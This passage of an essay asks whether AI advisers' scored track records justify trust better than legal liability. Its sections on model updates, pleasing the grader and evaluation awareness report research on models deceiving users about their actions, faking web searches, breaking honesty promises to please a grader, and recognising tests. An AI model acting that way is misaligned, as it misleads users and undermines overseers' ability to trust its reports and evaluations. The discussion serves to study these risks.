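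Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, compared with 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided at the time, but the superforecasters would have kept the better score whoever won it. They had been more confident than the market in the Democratic candidates in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, all of whom won. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain most of that, so the 16 races may provide only as much evidence as a few independent cases.

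### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest called FutureEval that avoids some of ForecastBench's problems. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same new questions as the bots in the same season. In spring 2026 there were 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each and could discuss it with one another. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

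Metaculus combines the ten professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their scores on questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot can't be picked for getting lucky on the questions both groups answered.

The score for each question is 100 times the difference between the bots' log score and the professionals' log score, where a log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

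| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals gave a 70% chance to something that happened, a score of −20 would mean the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 would mean they gave it 69.8%.

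The bots showed no steady improvement over the first four seasons, then closed most of the gap with the professionals within a year. Good Judgment wrote in July, before the spring result was out, that the professionals had won every season by a large margin. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the spring result in September. The professionals did better on 64% of that season's questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won.

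The professionals' summer lead of 0.26 points had a p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence of who was better. These figures imply a margin of error wide enough that either team could really have been about six points ahead, which would be a meaningful difference.

Individual professionals still have an edge at the top. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bot also matters a great deal. A team made up of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the best bots had scored two years earlier. A client who hears that AI now matches professional forecasters and signs up with the first system they find may get much worse forecasts.

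### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems compete individually on about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives the summer standings as of 20 August, when the contest was still under way. A bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of the best human with 621, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

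De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He has an interest in saying this, because he works with Preseen, the company whose system came third in the spring. But his explanation is plausible. He says people often rely on judgment because proper research would take too long, and an AI agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The agents still have trouble with web pages that people read easily, and they are sometimes too confident.

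De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition match, and fifty questions are too few to rank the leaders reliably. Astral Codex Ten noted in July that few of the spring's top ten were also near the top in the summer, as one would expect if luck decides much of the order. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), so it has no winner yet.

Together, these contests provide strong evidence that the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as very good human ones on short-term questions with clear answers, but much weaker evidence that AI is more accurate.

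### Where the record is thin

The pump maker wants to know whether a foundry will deliver on time, but also what will happen if it signs with one foundry rather than another. The second question calls for a conditional forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems didn't seem to fully understand conditional questions. Researchers at the institute told him that the systems were probably still worse at them than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average intelligent person. The researchers expected a better measure within a few months.

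Even a good conditional forecast can lead to bad decisions. Alexander's example is a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election. They may win because the economy is already bad, so a correct forecast would link their victory to a bad economy without showing that voting for them does harm. Similarly, if firms used a certain foundry mainly when they were already behind schedule, its customers' projects would tend to finish late even if its castings always arrived on time.

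One possible solution is to ask the AI for a separate forecast under each combination of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. An AI system could work through them all, though nobody would ask a person to. At least one company is trying something like this, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

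Causal forecasts are hard to test for the same reason that recommendations are hard to score. The institute is trying to avoid this problem by using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on as often as they like, so they can observe the decision's effect directly. It is unclear how relevant a good record in *Freeciv* would be to a government's tax policy. But researchers could at least use the game to test whether a system that does well on ordinary forecasts is less accurate on causal ones.

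Human and AI forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, top forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November, as Understanding AI reported, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI.

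Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that most underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

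These misses are correlated, because someone who underestimates how fast AI improves will be wrong about revenue, test scores and mathematical proofs together. A long list of failures may therefore come from one mistake. Some experts whom Alexander mentions don't think the subject poses a special problem. Still, the people who did worst on Todd's list had the best general forecasting records, so a client who chose AI advisers by their scores in geopolitics would have chosen badly. The company leaders who came closest had a financial stake in the outcome and are usually dismissed as salesmen.

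### Advice followed through to the patient

Forecasting contests measure whether an adviser was right, but not whether anyone who took the advice was better off. Medicine has begun to produce evidence about whether advice helps, and the best example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported the results for about 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to screening by radiologists who used AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. Random assignment let the researchers compare how the two options turned out.

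The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

To calculate those percentages, the researchers counted the cancers that screening had missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening was due. The AI group had 12% fewer of these, but the difference was not statistically significant. This figure matters more to the women, because finding more cancers at screening helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm, and some cancers grow too slowly ever to do so. Even with 106,000 participants, the trial could not determine whether AI reduced missed cancers, because they are rare.

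The trial also tested a combination of AI and radiologists. A doctor who could lose their licence still checked the AI's advice, so the result doesn't show how well the AI would do if nobody with a stake checked it.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a more dramatic record, but on a much easier kind of test. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes how the system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

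Microsoft could mark the answers at once because other doctors had already solved these cases, but that also makes the scores hard to apply to a clinic. Published cases carry the same risk of leaks as old forecasting questions unless they appeared after the system's training ended. Journals also print cases that are unusual and were eventually solved, whereas many people who visit a doctor have something trivial or never get a diagnosis. An adviser that always looks for a rare disease would do well on the journal's cases but could put many healthy people through needless tests. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but no patient acted on the advice, so the test could not measure how many people the advice helped or harmed.

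## Does an AI's record hold for the advice it gives in use?

A record is evidence about the next recommendation only if the same adviser is answering the same kind of question in the same way. With a human consultant, the pump maker can mostly assume this, because the person who forecast last year's deliveries also forecasts this year's. With an AI system, any of these conditions can change without the pump maker noticing.

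### Is an updated system still the same adviser?

AI models often go out of use before the outcomes they forecast are known. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) finished writing the test questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in late July 2026 and published the results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 had come out in between. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the models they had used to develop the questions, and was sending requests for it to a newer model. A firm that had scored the old model and kept requesting it by name would have received advice from a model it had never scored.

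An AI's record can also depend on how much it reasons before it answers, which users can often choose. At a lower setting, the share of simple sums and rule-following tasks that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got right every time fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its reliability at reading images barely changed. If the pump maker scores a system at one setting and then switches to a lower one to save money, the record may hold for some questions and not for others.

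A model's behaviour can change even while its name stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to measure how often four OpenAI models misbehaved, for example by deceiving users about what the models had done. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those periods, which may be part of the reason.

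The EU's AI Act sets out when a changed system needs a new assessment. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in border control, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and must monitor it afterwards. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, explains that a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act treats as creating a new system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

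Ferrario's example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak brings in many more older patients, so the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many doctors disagree and want a full reassessment. Ferrario would side with the doctors unless the provider had planned for the changes. On his account, a system remains the same only if its function, the standards it must meet and its overall performance against them stay the same.

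An AI adviser on foundries would probably not count as high-risk, but the pump maker could still use either test. Neither quite fits its problem. Under Ferrario's test, an update that only improved accuracy would create a new system, while the legal test would let a provider retrain a system as planned and keep its certificate, even if its answers about foundries changed. The firm needs to know whether the old score predicts the new one, and it can only learn that from evidence.

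Williams and colleagues used two methods to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other had GPT-5.4 write new replies in old conversations and counted the misbehaviour. The reruns were closer to the true rate for only 11 of the 20 kinds and no better overall. But where the true rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were closer in 8 cases out of 11. A predecessor's record is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it tends to fail when the new version behaves differently. It also can't reveal a new fault, such as when GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

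### Running the new version on old cases

An AI system can answer old questions quickly, so the pump maker could build a record for a new version within days by giving it the files on every past order with the outcomes left out.

The new version may have been trained on the answers, however. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models on 568 questions that had settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models gave the correct answer a probability close to 100%. Without those questions, the models' average Brier scores worsened from 0.16–0.18 to 0.21–0.25. Leakage doesn't explain the whole difference, because the filter also removes easy questions. The human crowd's score on the same events worsened too, from 0.084 to 0.100.

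The pump maker is better placed than most clients because it has never published its delivery records. But some providers train new models on their users' conversations, so the firm may have supplied the answers itself by discussing late deliveries with the old version. The firm would be safer using only orders that settled after the new version's training data ended. If it settles 100 orders a year and the data ended six months ago, that leaves 50. With the variability assumed earlier for two consultants, 50 orders give an 80% chance of detecting a gap in Brier score of about 0.06, twice the gap between the skilled consultant and the one who always said 80%. The firm would therefore notice only if the new version was much worse.

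A rerun also has to recreate the conditions of use. Williams and colleagues' largest error was for the calculator trick, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies and found in 35.2. This seems to have happened mainly because their test environment differed from the live one. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

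### Short questions and open-ended advice

The questions in the forecasting contests described earlier are mostly about clearly defined events a few weeks or months away. The pump maker is more likely to ask whether it should rely on one foundry or split its orders between two. A good answer might depend on something the firm hasn't mentioned, such as both foundries buying their iron from the same supplier. There is also no date by which the firm will know whether the advice was right.

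Even among short questions, a correct answer to one may be weak evidence that a model will answer the next correctly. The exam by Kelly and colleagues has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86%.

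If errors struck at random, an adviser that was right 97% of the time would get sixteen out of sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The models did so more often because they fail some questions on every attempt and others on none. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failure had failures on only one of their four questions, so a client who checked one of the other three would have had no warning. The usual score also hides large differences in dependability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29 points behind when every answer had to be right.

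People aren't perfectly reliable either. Those who tried one question from each group got 91% right, and they answered each question only once. But people and models find different things hard. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Clients normally assume that someone who solves hard problems can manage easy ones, but they can't assume this of an AI adviser.

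Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had got wrong, so the models' failure rates on them don't apply to ordinary advice. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which would matter for a drawing of a casting but not for a table of delivery dates. In another 8%, the model answered the familiar version of a question and overlooked the detail that had changed. An adviser with that weakness could read a hundred standard supply contracts correctly and then miss an unusual clause in the next one.

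A better record would come from questions that clients actually ask. Many of OpenAI's usual safety tests use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use. The usual tests predicted the direction of the change correctly only 54% of the time, while reruns of a random sample of real conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time. Even a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 helped somewhat in comparing later models, with reruns identifying the better of two in 64% of cases.

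Someone still has to grade open-ended advice, and if a model does it, that model may share the adviser's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they accepted any wrong answer they would also have given.

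### How training on a score works

For an AI system, a score works as a training signal, not as a threat to future business.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, trained an open model from OpenAI on 7,076 questions about news events. For each question, the model received only information from before a cutoff date and wrote eight separate answers, each with reasoning and a probability. A program scored every answer against the outcome and compared each score with the average of the eight. It then adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely.

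The table shows the calculation for four answers about a delivery that arrived on time.

| Stated chance of on-time delivery | Brier score | Better than average by |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.145 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.065 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.005 |
| 40% | 0.36 | −0.205 |

Scoring this one delivery rewards overconfidence, because the most confident forecast scores best whenever the castings arrive on time. But if similar foundries are late three times in ten, forecasts of 90% lose more on the late orders than they gain on the others. Over thousands of questions, training therefore favours forecasts of 70%.

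On 965 new questions, training on the Brier score improved the model's average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Quoting the base rate would have scored 0.204. The typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 11 percentage points to 6, and to 4 in a version trained on the log score. Discrimination improved less. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the model rated the one that happened as more likely 75% of the time, up from 72%.

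A client might get part of this benefit for less money by correcting an untrained model's probabilities afterwards, as Mandel and Barnes did for the Canadian analysts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends comparing the two approaches with equal data and computing power.

Training can improve a system's research as well. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that searches for its own evidence and forecasts the same event on several dates. On 230 new events, the outcome the agent rated most likely was correct 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Ye and colleagues also gave one version the evidence that another had collected, and showed that both the searching and the probabilities had improved.

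### Rewards that spoil the probabilities

Developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained this way gets no extra reward for expressing doubt, and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) warns that it is likely to be overconfident.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative from MIT researchers, who subtract a Brier penalty from the simple reward. A model that states confidence q in its answer earns 2q − q² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. This is the formula 2my − m² from the earlier discussion of recommendations, so the model does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

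The log score would fail here. A model with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, if it honestly reported 50% confidence. It could guarantee a score of 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

A common shortcut can also undo a proper scoring rule. Many training programs divide each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, which keeps the adjustments to a similar size. Suppose the true chance of an on-time delivery is 80% and the model's answers cluster around that figure. When the castings arrive on time, all the answers score well and the spread is small, so the division makes the adjustment larger. When the castings are late, the spread is about four times as wide. On-time deliveries therefore get four times as much weight as they should, and the training pulls the model towards

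(0.8 × 4) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1) = 94%.

Ye and colleagues derive the general formula and, like Turtel and colleagues, leave out the division. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the shortcut made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the most likely answer was right, so a client who checked only the share of correct answers would have missed the problem.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system trained daily on real outcomes, whose forecasts generally improved over eight days. But daily training changes the system slightly, so its track record is always partly out of date.

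### Pleasing the grader

When a real event determines the score, a system that can't influence the event or the marking can score well only by forecasting well. But open-ended advice is marked by a person or a model, which may give a high score to an answer that only looks good.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether training can make a model follow its grader against the wishes of its users or developers. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and gave copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. The later versions followed the grader more often. In one test, a late version that had promised to be honest broke that promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed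 the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Most of the tests involved programming and none involved training on forecasting scores, so the effect may be weaker or absent in a forecaster. But it would be hard to detect from a track record, because a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty would earn the same record as one that is honest regardless. The two would behave differently when no grader was present, as is usually the case when people ask for advice.

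### Telling a test from real use

A model could behave this way only if it could tell when it was being graded. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

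OpenAI's tests were even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it identified at least 98.9% of the tests of each traditional type and mistook only 5% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style wording. A forecasting question with a deadline and carefully defined terms is probably easy to recognise as a test too.

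Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which altering models' internal sense of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, but by different amounts and in different directions. In another study it cites, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers.

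*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developers' model made such remarks in tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar for most of the safety tests, but the developers warn that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

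The pump maker can avoid much of the problem by asking for a probability with every real recommendation and scoring them all, rather than holding separate tests. The record is then drawn from the advice itself. The pump maker could also ask about the same foundry twice, once as a formal forecasting question and once in ordinary conversation, and investigate any large difference between the answers.

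### One adviser with many clients

If 1,000 firms each hire a different consultant, and each consultant independently has a 5% chance of making a ruinous mistake in any year, about 50 firms will suffer each year, and almost never more than 75. If all the firms instead use one AI adviser with a 5% chance each year of a mistake that ruins everyone, no firm suffers in most years, but about once in twenty years all 1,000 do. The average number of firms harmed per year is the same in both cases. But the AI adviser has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, and its record would then look perfect.

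Real systems fall between these extremes, because clients ask different questions and use different models. But using several models helps less than one might expect. The forecasting errors of Spiro's three models, each built by a different company, had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for correlated cases, three such forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

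Kim and colleagues avoided that complication by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched a third of the time, though some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people might share those mistakes too. The most accurate models had the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that company names are a poor guide to whether models fail independently, and that auditors should compare how the models behave. In one group of four questions in Kelly and colleagues' exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but there were few failures on the other three.

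Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect a job market. Twenty employers with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone all the models underrated would also have received no interview. A sound foundry could likewise lose orders from every pump maker if the AI models they used all underrated it.

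Track records may make this worse by giving every firm a good reason to pick the same adviser. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared method can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than independent, less precise judgments would. Good advice can also become bad when too many people follow it. A foundry that delivers on time to ten customers may be late for nearly everyone after an AI adviser sends it a thousand more, and no record from before those customers arrived would have shown this.

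Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared. But the study had only about a one in four chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and skilled forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

### Keeping score during use

Monitoring advice in use can show whether a record still holds after a change in the adviser, the questions or the number of clients. Williams and colleagues found their 21-fold error only because they repeated the measurements on real conversations after the model's release. The pump maker could do something similar by recording the model version, settings and instructions with every recommendation and then scoring the outcome. If the system gives 40 separate orders an 85% chance of arriving on time, about six should be late. If twelve or more are late, the firm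 should stop relying on the old record, because that would happen only about 1% of the time if the forecasts were right and the orders independent.

This warning could take months to arrive, and by then the provider may have replaced the model. Consistency checks are faster because they don't depend on the outcome. The firm can ask the same question in four ways and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, at least one answer is wrong, but the system could also repeat the same mistake all four times.

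DeBardeleben argues that the process that proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor. The research on shared errors suggests that a second AI model, even from another company, may not be independent enough. The pump maker's goods-inwards records are a better check, because no model's opinion affects when the castings arrive.

A single firm can't detect a failure that is spread thinly across thousands of clients, because it sees only its own late delivery. The provider could see the pattern, or a shared register could reveal it. Having one adviser then becomes an advantage, since the provider can correct the fault for everyone at once, whereas a thousand consultants might each have to learn from their own mistake. But the correction produces a new version, which also needs checking.

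Even large-scale monitoring can miss very rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling the conversations most likely to go wrong more often, then correcting the estimated failure rate for the uneven sampling.

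## Is a scored record a stronger ground for trust than liability?

A client may feel safer with an adviser they could sue than with one who merely has a good record. For AI advisers, the argument that the record is the better reason for trust has four steps:

1. Clients should trust advice to the extent that it is likely to be accurate.
2. A large scored record measures accuracy better than a few lawsuits do.
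3. AI systems can build very large records.
4. An AI system's record is therefore a better reason to trust it than liability could be.

The conclusion may mean only that a record helps the pump maker choose between advisers better than the right to sue does, or, more strongly, that the firm would be little worse off without that right. The evidence for the weaker claim is much better.

### Should trust follow accuracy?

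Clients care about how much errors cost as well as how often they happen. A consultant who is wrong 5% of the time, at $1 million per error, costs the pump maker an average of $50,000 per recommendation. Another who is wrong 10% of the time, at $100,000 per error, costs it an average of $10,000, so the pump maker should choose the second consultant despite the higher error rate.

A defender of records can reply that the record should count dollars instead of errors. That works if losses don't vary too much. But as an earlier section showed, an adviser rewarded for the client's profit is in effect a shareholder, and so has a stake again.

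Liability also affects who bears the loss. If two consultants are equally accurate and charge the same, but only one will refund the firm's losses, the firm should hire that one. One can fairly reply that the refund is a reason to buy from this consultant but not to believe the advice, and that the firm could get the same protection from an insurer, but many people have no such insurance. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) estimated that about 85% of Americans had health insurance, but could say only that at least a third of workers had some disability cover.

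### What do lawsuits reveal?

Lawsuits are a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose one consultant's foundries deliver late 15% of the time and another's 20%, and one late delivery in fifty leads to a lawsuit. Over 200 orders each, the better consultant has about a 55% chance of never facing a lawsuit and the worse one about 45%, so a clean legal history is almost no help in telling them apart. A count of late deliveries would put the better consultant ahead about 90% of the time.

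Rare punishment also makes lawsuits less useful to people outside the case. Fluet and Mungan (2022) show in *Reputational versus Beckerian Sanctions* that when punishment becomes less likely, verdicts carry less information about who has done wrong and do less damage to reputations.

But a lawsuit can reveal facts that no score contains. A court can make a company hand over internal documents, which may show that the consultant took a commission or that a provider knew about a fault and did nothing. The AI adviser described earlier, which gave honest probabilities but wrote more warmly about a sponsor, would have a spotless record, and its instructions might emerge only in court. The legal scholar Roy Shapira argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017) that the strength of market forces depends partly on the legal system, and that reputational penalties may become less accurate without the threat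 of litigation.

Polinsky and Shavell, who are sceptical of product liability, accept that lawsuits may be the first thing to draw attention to a drug's side effects. It is hard to say how often this happens with advice, because many cases settle and the parties often keep the terms secret.

### Harm that a huge record misses

AI systems can produce huge records, but as explained earlier, a million correlated cases may provide only as much evidence as a hundred independent ones, and a record may belong to a version of the system that no longer exists. Some harm also never enters the record.

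According to Polinsky and Shavell, consumers are less likely to notice harm that is small, infrequent, hard to trace, concealed or slow to appear. A scorekeeper would miss most of these harms too. If an AI adviser recommends a foundry whose castings arrive on time but crack after eight years, the delivery record shows a success. Someone could correct the record once the castings crack, but by then the provider will probably have replaced the model several times.

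Liability covers such harm unevenly. The pump maker might still sue after eight years, if the law allows claims that late and the firm can prove the connection. Courts have occasionally relaxed what victims must prove. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let people harmed before birth by the drug DES recover from its makers according to each maker's share of the market. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, report that most state high courts have since refused to extend this rule to other products. A firm that had consulted three AI systems and couldn't tell which one's mistake caused the loss would probably struggle to recover damages.

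### Would advisers be as careful without liability?

Losing liability would matter less if it did little to make products or advice safer. Polinsky and Shavell argue that it often does little for the safety of widely sold products. They credit liability with making products safer, making prices reflect risk and compensating the injured, but argue that only what it adds to the work of markets, regulators and insurers should count. Customers can punish a firm severely without a lawsuit. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules.

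They looked at three industries in which litigation grew quickly:

- Makers of light aircraft spent $24 million on claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- Lawsuits against makers of a common childhood vaccine rose from an average of 2 a year to 217 within a decade. The vaccine did not become any safer.
- A study of American road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect of liability. In five case studies of vehicle defects, its author concluded that liability had never been necessary for a safety improvement, though it might have brought some forward.

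Polinsky and Shavell weigh these small benefits against the cost of the system. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that the evidence is much too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law, and that few other laws would pass the same test. They point out that accepting the argument would end even ordinary negligence claims against the makers of widely sold products. The studies also have an important limit, because they compare a lot of liability with somewhat less and so can't show how firms would behave with none. A vaccine maker also can't respond to lawsuits with a safer vaccine if nobody has developed one.

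Polinsky and Shavell say that their method would also apply to services such as medicine and accounting, though the conclusions might differ. Applied to advice, it implies that liability adds least for a famous AI system with millions of users, because journalists and regulators watch it closely. Liability adds more for a small consultant, whose mistakes only a few clients hear about.

They also make an exception for harm to strangers. If a bad casting makes a pump burst and flood the house next door, the neighbours could not have protected themselves by reading the adviser's record, because they never chose the adviser. Customers might not punish the adviser for harm to someone else, so the case for liability is stronger here.

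### Liability makes reputation cheaper

*Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2016) also models what happens when liability and reputation operate together. Customers in the model can't see how careful a firm is. They stop buying for a while after each accident, and the threat of losing their business keeps the firm careful. But careful firms have accidents too, so customers sometimes boycott a firm that did nothing wrong, and both sides lose trade that would have benefited them.

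Suppose a consultant charges $10,000 per job, and careful work costs the consultant $7,000 while careless work costs nothing. Careful work goes wrong one time in ten, and careless work always goes wrong. Care pays if

δ(1 − π)(1 − δᵀ)V ≥ c.

Here c is the $7,000 cost of care, π is the one-in-ten chance that careful work fails, and T is the number of jobs the consultant loses after a failure. V is the present value of a careful consultant's business, allowing for future boycotts. The discount factor δ is 0.9, so a dollar from the next job is worth 90 cents now.

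With these numbers, clients have to boycott the consultant for at least five jobs after every failure. With a shorter boycott, the consultant would do better by being careless. Now suppose each failure costs the client $4,000, and a court that can tell who was careful makes careless consultants pay it. That adds $3,600 to the left side of the condition (the $4,000 comes one job later), and a boycott of two jobs is enough. The boycott has to last three jobs if consultants must pay after every failure, careful or not, or if the court makes only those it judges careless pay but misjudges both careful and careless consultants one time in five.

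Ganuza and colleagues prove that every liability rule they consider shortens the boycott, and that punishing only carelessness shortens it most. Clients can do better still if they see the court's decision, because they can then boycott mainly the consultants found liable. The model leaves out the cost of running the courts, so it doesn't show that liability is worth having overall.

The model is also a weaker objection to scored records than to ordinary reputation. Its clients react to one failure at a time, and a single failure is weak evidence of carelessness. A record of several hundred cases is much better evidence. Ganuza and colleagues note that if accidents revealed carelessness perfectly, the threat of a boycott could keep a patient firm careful without a boycott ever taking place. A good record could therefore prevent some of the needless boycotts that liability prevents.

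Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, find that damages have an advantage over boycotts even after counting the cost of lawsuits. If a court raises damages from $50,000 to $60,000, a few more clients will sue, which adds legal costs. But clients who would have sued anyway also receive $10,000 more, which increases deterrence without adding lawsuits. A longer boycott, by contrast, always destroys more trade. Baker and Choi also examine litigation as a source of information for later customers. In the abstract of a related paper, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Paper on Formal and Informal Sanctions in Consumer Protection*, they describe the task as balancing the cost of lawsuits against the trade that reputational penalties destroy.

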